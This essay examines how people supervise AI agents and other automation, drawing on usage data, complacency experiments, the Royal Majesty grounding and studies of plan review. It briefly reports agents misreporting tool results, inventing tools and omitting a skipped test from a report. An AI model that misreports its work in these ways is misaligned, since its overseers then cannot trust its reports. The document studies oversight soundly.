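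Part of the difference may be because long tasks contain too many actions for anyone to approve each one. A developer who reviews the plan and the finished program may supervise a compiler project well without being involved in most of its tool calls. Anthropic also couldn't see reviews done later in its customers' own systems. But the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. If such errors were more common for complex tasks, the real gap would be wider than 20 points.

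Complexity isn't a measure of how much harm a failure would do, either. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. We also can't tell from the API figures how likely failures are or how often checks catch them, so we can't use the threshold rule to judge whether users check complex tasks too little.

The strongest evidence that results can improve while people intervene less comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense for people to step in less when the agent succeeds more often. However, Anthropic used its own model to judge whether each session had succeeded, so a session could count as a success if both the user and the model missed an error.

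Anthropic argues that, if anything, people still give agents less freedom than they could handle. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the length of a turn is the time the agent actually ran. It may well make sense to give long tasks to an agent that fails half the time, but the user still has good reason to check the results.

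### The errors nobody counted

Telling whether users are supervising by exception or just checking less would require knowing how many errors they missed. The table shows why, assuming that users interrupt only when they notice an error. All its figures except the interruption rates are invented.

| | Turns with an error, per 100 | Share of errors noticed | Interruptions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
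| New users | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced users who supervise better | 12 | 75% | 9 | 3 |
| Experienced users who supervise worse | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |

Both groups of experienced users interrupt nine turns in a hundred. One group has become better at noticing errors and misses fewer than the newcomers. The other has taken on harder work, notices a smaller share of the errors and misses four times as many as the newcomers. Usage data show how often users interrupt, but not what share of errors they notice or how many they miss, and a larger sample would only make the interruption rate more precise.

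Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In 7% of Anthropic's sample, users stopped the agent because they already had enough help, and in 5% they had changed their minds. This makes it even harder to infer from interruptions which errors users noticed.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if human approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy gives it. The paper recommends recording how quickly reviewers approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends planting seriously incorrect proposals, which the system will block before they can do harm, to measure how often reviewers catch them.

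Such a test would also have to cover users on auto-approve. They see few prompts, so the testers would need to plant errors in the work itself and record whether users interrupted the agent or caught the errors in a later review. Anthropic's figures show only that experienced users do not simply stop supervising the agent. How much they miss while it works will remain unknown until someone tests newcomers and experienced users in this way on comparable tasks.

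### How well stated trust predicts checking

If trust strongly predicted how often people check automation, a company could use a questionnaire to find its careless reviewers. The most direct evidence comes from studies of where people look. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, Old Dominion University and NASA, 2023) combined three experiments that measured both trust and eye movements. People who trusted the automation more because of its performance looked at it less often.

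People may also trust automation because they understand its process and think it suits the task, or because they believe its designers built it for the right purpose. Neither kind of trust was associated with looking at the automation less often. If the same is true of AI agents, a developer who trusts an agent because its last hundred edits worked may watch it less, while one who trusts it because of the vendor's good intentions may not. But with only three experiments, Sato and colleagues could easily have missed a weak relation. It is also unclear whether trust makes people look less often, since looking less often can itself raise trust.

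Most studies measure how much people use automation, not how closely they watch it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that compared people's trust in automation with their dependence (the paper's term for reliance) on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. They also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust rose twice as fast.

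A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), looks more closely at the gap between trust and use. It tested 17 army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators simultaneously handled radio communications, tracked a target, managed resources and monitored a set of systems. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks at any time, or accept it when a prompt offered it because their performance had slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

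The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation and, after each trial, another about the system they had just used. Those who were generally more trusting also trusted this system more, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Their use depended far more on the task. Each aviator had four chances to automate each task, or 68 chances per task across the group. They took 59 for resource management and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload.

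Automation improved the aviators' scores without making the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have kept monitoring the system even while relying on it heavily. The researchers recorded eye movements but did not analyse them in this report, so the explanation remains a guess.

With only 17 people in the study, a simple correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relation between trust and use could have gone undetected. The short trials may help explain the lack of any difference between 70% and 90% reliability, and Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have found both levels good enough. Someone doing four tasks at once may be better off with automation that works 70% of the time than with none, and raising its reliability to 90% would not change the decision to use it.

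### Why reliability can move both while differences in trust predict little

Reliability can affect everyone's trust and reliance even if the most trusting people are not the ones who rely most. For example, four developers might each use two coding agents, one more reliable than the other, and rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. Their reliance on an agent is the percentage of its actions they accept unchecked.

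| Developer | Trust in the weaker agent | Reliance on the weaker agent | Trust in the better agent | Reliance on the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

With the better agent, every developer's trust rises by 20 points and her reliance by 10, so trust rises twice as much as reliance, as in Patton and Wickens's review. But for each agent separately, the correlation between the four developers' trust and their reliance is exactly zero. D trusts both agents most, but A and C accept more of the agents' work unchecked than D does.

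Such differences have ordinary causes. B may work on payment software, where a mistake is expensive, while A builds prototypes. People may also use the rating scale differently, so that A's 40 expresses as much confidence as D's 70. Self-confidence matters too, because two people with equal trust will make different choices if one is sure she could do better by hand. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that the use of automation is hard to predict because individuals differ widely and because trust, workload and risk interact.

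Trust may rise faster than reliance because trust can grow gradually, while the choice to rely on a machine is often closer to all or nothing. A developer who uses auto-approve only if she thinks an agent is at least 95% reliable won't start using it when the agent improves from 70% to 90%, though she will probably trust the agent more. Another developer who requires only 80% will start using it. Across many people with different requirements, reliance rises with reliability, but many people's trust changes while their behaviour stays the same.

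The example also shows how a statistic that mixes people and conditions can mislead. Pooling all eight pairs of figures gives a correlation of about 0.25, entirely because both numbers are higher for the better agent. Jieun Lee reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and time on automatic, using 324 runs by nine people. That figure combines differences between people with changes in the same person, so it doesn't show how well a stranger's trust predicts her behaviour. John Lee's model did much better partly because it followed each operator over time and allowed for her individual bias.

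Experiments that vary reliability also cannot show, on their own, that trust causes reliance. When people trust a better agent more and rely on it more, the added trust may be the cause, but they may also have learned directly that checking this agent is seldom worthwhile. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing the agent's performance, for instance by giving them different descriptions of the same agent, and then see whether they checked it differently.

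A single survey of trust is therefore a poor way for a company to find out who is checking too little. In the example, D would stand out in the survey, although A and C leave more of the agent's work unchecked. Surveying the same developers again after several months would be more informative, because a rise in one developer's trust doesn't depend on how her use of the scale compares with anyone else's. The company would still have to look at what she checks and which errors she misses.

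## Why people stop monitoring reliable automation

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

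The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came apart within about an hour of departure, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading alone. The receiver flagged these positions as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current, which pushed the ship steadily west. Going by the ship's logs, this lasted about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give.

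The receiver's warning was easy to miss. It was a one-second chirp, followed by the letters SOL and DR on a small screen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry, adds that the receiver stood in the chart room behind the bridge console and that the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. Yet the officers read their position off this receiver every hour to plot it on a chart. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

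The hourly plotting used the same faulty positions as the autopilot, so it couldn't reveal the error even though it looked like a check. The officers also relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions always agreed, so the alarm didn't sound.

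The ship had other instruments that did not depend on the GPS. Its receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer, who was on watch at the time, regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The real gap must have been much larger by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The crew had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

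There were signs outside the ship as well. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he accepted it as the right buoy because the GPS put the ship on course. It was probably another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar lights and then blue and white water dead ahead.

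The NTSB suggested that the officers may have stopped using a second source because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. It listed their overreliance first among the probable causes, but also blamed the bridge system's design and the cruise line, which had not bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The chief officer had been going to sea since 1971 and had spent 30 of the previous 36 months as a watch officer on this ship, so inexperience is not a good explanation. Even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when equipment fails, but the letters on the GPS receiver were visible for 33 hours.

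### A flight simulation with three tasks

One accident can't show how much the equipment's good record contributed to the crew's poor monitoring. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the effect of reliability in two experiments with 40 participants, using the same kind of flight simulation as Bagheri and Jamieson. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design more fully.

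Twenty-four adults simultaneously tracked a target with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four gauges. Automation corrected most of the 16 gauge malfunctions in each ten-minute block. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and participants had to notice the problem themselves.

For half of the participants, the automation's reliability was constant across blocks. It corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and nine for the others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The constant and variable groups therefore had the same number of missed malfunctions to find, on average.

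The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block on, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

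More surprisingly, people whose automation always corrected 14 malfunctions did no worse than those whose automation always corrected nine. The second group had seven malfunctions to find in every block but still monitored poorly. Within the range tested, poor monitoring came from the automation's consistency rather than its level of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of something when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if they keep encountering it in the same way. By this explanation, people don't form a settled view of automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes.

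The instructions may also have lowered detection rates. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Participants who neglected the gauges may partly have been following instructions. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups.

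More reliable automation can leave more malfunctions uncorrected. The variable-reliability automation missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, so 0.9 would remain if its users caught 80% of them. The automation that was always 87.5% reliable missed only two per block, but its users would have had to catch 55% of them to leave as few. In the experiment, people and automation together corrected more malfunctions in the variable-reliability group than in the constant-reliability group.

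Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. So when people missed malfunctions, it was because they had other work to do, not because they couldn't see them.

This may also explain why an earlier experiment found less complacency. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which participants did a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought this was because the session was too short and participants had only one task. The single task is the more convincing reason, since their own sessions lasted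 only half an hour each.

Prinzel reports that even after Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen in 1997, participants still did a poor job of monitoring automation whose reliability stayed constant.

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed far more often than anyone would accept in an autopilot, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested what happens when automation fails only once in a session. Many people who were busy with other tasks missed the failure, especially when it came late in the session. This test is closer to the situation facing a developer whose agent issues one dangerous command among several hundred. Because each participant had only one failure to find, the experiment measured the share of people who missed it but could not measure how often any one person would miss such failures.

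### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey brought these findings together in a 2010 review. They argued that complacency develops when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. People shift their attention from the task that seems to be running well on its own to the tasks that will go wrong without them. Trust influences how they divide their attention, but it does much less harm when they have nothing else to do.

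Moving attention in this way has benefits. In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues report, participants did the same three tasks, but the computer took over one of them completely for ten minutes at a time. Participants tracked the target better when the computer was handling the gauges or the fuel. This is why people automate work. A developer who answers email while an agent repairs her tests is using the agent as intended, and she would save little time by delegating if she had to watch it as closely as the single-task participants watched their gauges.

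People who keep monitoring may also have more trouble with other parts of their work. Prinzel found that participants who were more confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency but more limited in how they managed their workload.

In the gauge experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. This result fits the attentional account less well, because the constant-reliability group should have done better at those tasks if they had moved their attention to them from the gauges. The measures may have been too coarse to detect a small gain, or people who stopped watching the gauges may not have used the freed attention for anything else.

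Competing tasks are probably the main reason busy people stop monitoring, but people also monitor poorly when almost nothing happens for hours. The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports this second explanation. The sea was calm, visibility was good, and the officers do not seem to have been overloaded. The autopilot's own manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it, and Prinzel notes that aviation incident reports mention daydreaming and "spacing out" from boredom. A developer can experience both problems in one afternoon if she runs an agent in the background while doing other work, then sits through a long run with nothing else to do.

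Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not remove it. This makes sense if attention is the cause. Practice may make each task easier, but the tasks still compete for attention, and people also gain more experience of the automation working. In the gauge experiment, the difference between the two groups grew over the twelve blocks. An experienced developer may also use her extra capacity to run a second agent, leaving her with no more attention for each agent than before.

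### Training with an aid that fails

In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested practice with automation that fails, rather than automation that works. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the experiment. The participants supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a spacecraft within safe limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis.

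The simulation hid tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure the share of these that a participant opened before accepting the diagnosis. This gave them a standard of adequate checking that did not depend on whether anything went wrong, as Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

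During training, some participants worked with an aid that occasionally gave wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that this could happen. Those who had experienced the wrong diagnoses checked more thoroughly in the later test, although the training did not eliminate complacency. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of the participants accepted it. They had generally not been verifying its earlier diagnoses properly.

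The improvement was narrow, however. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that in a 2006 study by the same group, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses did not look at the readings more often while the aid indicated no fault. They had learned to question the aid's diagnoses, but they still assumed that nothing was wrong when it didn't give one.

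Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse. The aid always gave correct diagnoses in training, but for half of the participants it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. Participants who had experienced these misses later opened about 19 readings a minute in the periods before a fault, compared with about 14 for those who had only heard a warning. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. But they did not check diagnoses more thoroughly, as both groups opened about 60% of the necessary readings. About three-quarters of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end.

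| What the aid did wrong in training | Checking of diagnoses afterwards | Watching while no alarm showed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong diagnoses | More thorough | No clear change |
| Failed to raise alarms | No change | More frequent |

Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are imprecise. But the two kinds of training had opposite effects, which makes it unlikely that trainees had simply become more careful in general.

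This seems to conflict with Muir and Moray's milk plant study, in which operators who lost trust in one function of a pump also trusted its other functions less. The two results may be compatible, because Muir and Moray's finding is about how much operators trusted the pumps, whereas Bahner and colleagues recorded what people clicked on. Distrust could spread from one function to another without changing how people check the automation.

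If the results carry over to coding agents, a developer who has caught an agent writing a faulty database migration will probably read the next migration more carefully. But she may be no more likely to look for problems the agent has not mentioned, such as a skipped test. She would need to experience that kind of failure too to learn to look for it.

Experience also worked much better than a warning. The experimenters had told every participant that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, yet 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed the first fault that came without an alarm. Only 22% of them missed the second, so one failure on the job taught them roughly what the others had learned in training. Missing a fault does no harm in a simulated spacecraft, but at a company it could mean a deleted customer database, and paying for the training would be better than letting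 staff learn that way.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the approach with 88 engineering students. The aid gave some of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session, followed by a run of correct ones. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. At the end of the session, 4.5% of all the students who had seen an early failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Checking may not explain the whole difference, because some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

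The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that checking steadily declines as a system proves itself. Students who had not met an early failure came to trust the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of readings they opened did not fall significantly. Students were also no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Bahner and colleagues had also found no significant decline over time, although their participants left about 40% of the necessary readings unopened from the start. Many people may settle early on a level of checking that is too low, rather than gradually stop. That would also fit the gauge experiment, where the groups diverged within 20 minutes. But laboratory sessions last a few hours at most and are watched by an experimenter, so they may not reveal a decline in someone like the chief officer of the Royal Majesty,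 who had stood watch on the ship for 30 months.

### Losing the ability to check

The students in the spacecraft experiments could do the work themselves because they had spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand before using the aid. People who have supervised automation for years may not have practiced this for a long time, so they may check poorly even when they are willing to check.

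The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process control. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, and leaves them the situations it can't handle. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so she will need to do something unusual. Bainbridge argued that she therefore needs to be more skilled than average and less busy, yet automation has made her less practised.

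Reviewing an agent's work requires much of the same knowledge as taking it over. A developer who no longer writes database migrations may read every line of one and not see that it will lock a table for an hour. When she catches a smaller share of the errors, each check is less useful, so she has good reason to check less often, which gives her even less practice.

Short periods of automation don't seem to harm manual performance. In the experiment where the computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss when participants went back to doing everything by hand. But ten minutes is too short for a skill to decay, and the researchers said that longer periods still needed testing.

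In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge of the task. They are especially worried about beginners, who may never acquire the skills needed to supervise an agent. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, for instance when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in a language she doesn't know.

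Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could worsen the agent's behavior. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve whatever reads well, training could reward agents for producing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They infer this risk from how such systems are trained and do not report a case of it.

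They discuss the objection that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may do the same with agents. If so, the present difficulties are temporary, and designing systems around them would be a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent must authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Second, users already report that their thinking and attention have suffered, and one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are improving so quickly that people may not have time to adapt, and some improvements make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport tools' results.

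The first reply gives good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder than adapting to search engines, although it doesn't show that anyone's skills decline. The second addresses skill more directly, but the evidence is weak. People are poor judges of their own abilities, and weaker brain connectivity during essay writing may only mean that the writer was doing less of the work then. The third reply could support either side, because a more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch.

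Better evidence comes from comparing how well people work without AI before and after they get used to having it. Budzyń and colleagues published such a comparison in 2025, using data from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

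These were experienced specialists, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. The study also measured how doctors performed without the AI, rather than how well they checked what it had marked. Reviewers still need that unaided skill when the AI misses something, because there is then no mark to check.

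## Why errors survive a review

An omission error is missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it. A doctor in the Polish colonoscopy centres makes one if she overlooks a growth because the AI failed to mark it. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. The doctor makes one if she removes healthy tissue because the AI marked it, without looking more closely. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both errors to people using a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves.

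Users who still review an agent's work can make both commission and omission errors. Suppose an agent reports to a developer that it has finished a database migration and that one old column is no longer in use. She makes a commission error when she reads the report and approves deleting the column, although a search would have shown that the billing program still reads it. She makes an omission error when she doesn't think to ask about a test that the agent skipped and left out of the report.

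### Missed events and wrong instructions in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, her report to NASA from about 1998, Skitka measured how often people make both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

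The aid did not report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them, or 3%, so the events were not hard to see. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

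Even so, students who used the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Whether that improvement justifies using the aid depends on how much harm the errors do. Five extra correct responses would not make up for a wrong instruction that leads someone to shut down a working engine.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier and her co-authors tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false alert, although the experimenters reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire.

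Adding a second reviewer may not reduce the number of missed errors. Skitka tested this with 48 students who flew alone and 48 pairs. On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than students flying alone. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected a fall that large, so the pairs' errors were evidently not independent. Both students had the same aid, each may have left the watching to the other, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. A second developer who reads the same agent's summary may likewise catch few additional errors.

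Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor telling students that they must verify had any effect. One group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Remembering to question an instruction is easier than remembering to check for events when no instruction appears. Bahner and colleagues found a similar split in the spacecraft simulation, where trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not watch more closely while the aid was silent.

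### Failing to look or failing to believe

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and given them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people the conflicting evidence directly. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges, and with the nearest airport either close or far away.

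The students generally chose the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Sixty-nine other students, who imagined a similar conflict between a car's computer and its gauges, also showed no overall preference for the computer. Since people weigh the other evidence sensibly when they can't avoid seeing it, Skitka concluded that they make commission errors because they don't look at it.

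That is probably too simple. The students learned from the scenarios exactly how reliable each source was and that the two disagreed, whereas a pilot has to notice the disagreement herself. Some students in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment opened every reading they needed and still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. They may not have understood the readings, or they may have trusted the aid more.

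An AI agent's plan can also be hard to check, because the reviewer often has to judge from the text alone whether it will work. The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, could check the aid against independent gauges that were always right.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people make that judgement. The researchers recruited 347 people online to supervise an agent that did everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill. They analysed results from 248 of them, after excluding people who failed attention checks and four outliers. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and half had to accept it. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action and others let the agent run on its own. This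 gave four groups of about 60, and everyone did the same six tasks.

For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored each answer as follows:

calibrated trust = 1 for trusting a correct plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise.

Three of the agent's six plans had flaws. The table shows the range of average scores across the four groups and how often the agent got the task right in the two groups that could not edit its plan.

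| Task | Agent's plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results from the unedited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 72–78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 42–44% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 0.80–0.97 | 89–95% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 0.82–0.90 | 91–98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 0.75–0.85 | 6–23% |

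Being able to edit the plan did not improve calibrated trust on any task, and made it slightly worse on the alarm task. All four groups averaged a calibrated trust score of 0.50 or 0.51 across the six tasks. Because half of the plans were flawed, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.5. In the two groups that could not edit, participants trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the correct ones, so whether they trusted a plan was unrelated to whether it was correct.

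He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan covered both trades in detail but put them under a single main step. The agent could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a reader who forgot it would find nothing wrong with the plan.

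However, the score compares trust with the quality of the plan, while the question was about the outcome. The flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome but scored 0. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted that plan scored 1, even though most of them ended up with the wrong trip. The currency trades are the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because that plan never worked unless someone changed it.

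Refusal to take part doesn't fully explain the low scores, since 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also changed plans that had nothing wrong with them, and a reviewer who can't tell good plans from bad ones will sometimes break a good one. On the alarm task, the success rate was between 89% and 95% for those who had to accept the agent's plan, and between 75% and 82% for those who could edit it.

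Approving each action helped with the Japan trip, where the mistake happened after the planning. About 22% of participants who approved each action got the right itinerary, compared with about 5% of those who let the agent run on its own. Still, more than three-quarters of the participants who approved each action missed the error. Approving actions also did not improve calibrated trust in the results.

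The study's agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. The agent got about a third of tasks wrong even when its plan was correct. Current models would do far better, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to today's agents. But its finding about people may still apply. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write well, so the mistakes that remain may be no easier to see.

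### A reasonable process taken as proof

Reviewing finished work should be easier, because the user can see what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small experiments on this kind of review. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington ran them with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each experiment had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

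In the first experiment, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

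The second experiment tested three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. But each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longest with the checklist.

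When people explained in writing why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the answer was right because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A reasonable process is evidence of a correct answer, though often very weak evidence. Suppose an agent answers correctly 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a correct answer and 85% of runs with a wrong one. Before a reviewer sees the process, the odds that the answer is correct are 4 to 1. Seeing a reasonable process multiplies those odds by 95/85, which gives about 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so reading the whole account should make her only two percentage points more confident.

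Now suppose she looks up the ticket prices herself, and they match the agent's figures in 95% of the runs with a correct answer but only 10% of those with a wrong one. A match multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9.5, which brings them to 38 to 1, or a probability of 97%. The prices are better evidence than the agent's process because they usually differ from the agent's figures when the answer is wrong. The process often looks the same either way, since an agent can visit the right website, follow the right steps and still read the wrong number.

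People also took the presence of evidence as a reason to believe the answer. Some were satisfied that the display showed support for every requirement they could think of, without having opened all the screenshots that were supposed to provide it.

### A clearer display and more confident mistakes

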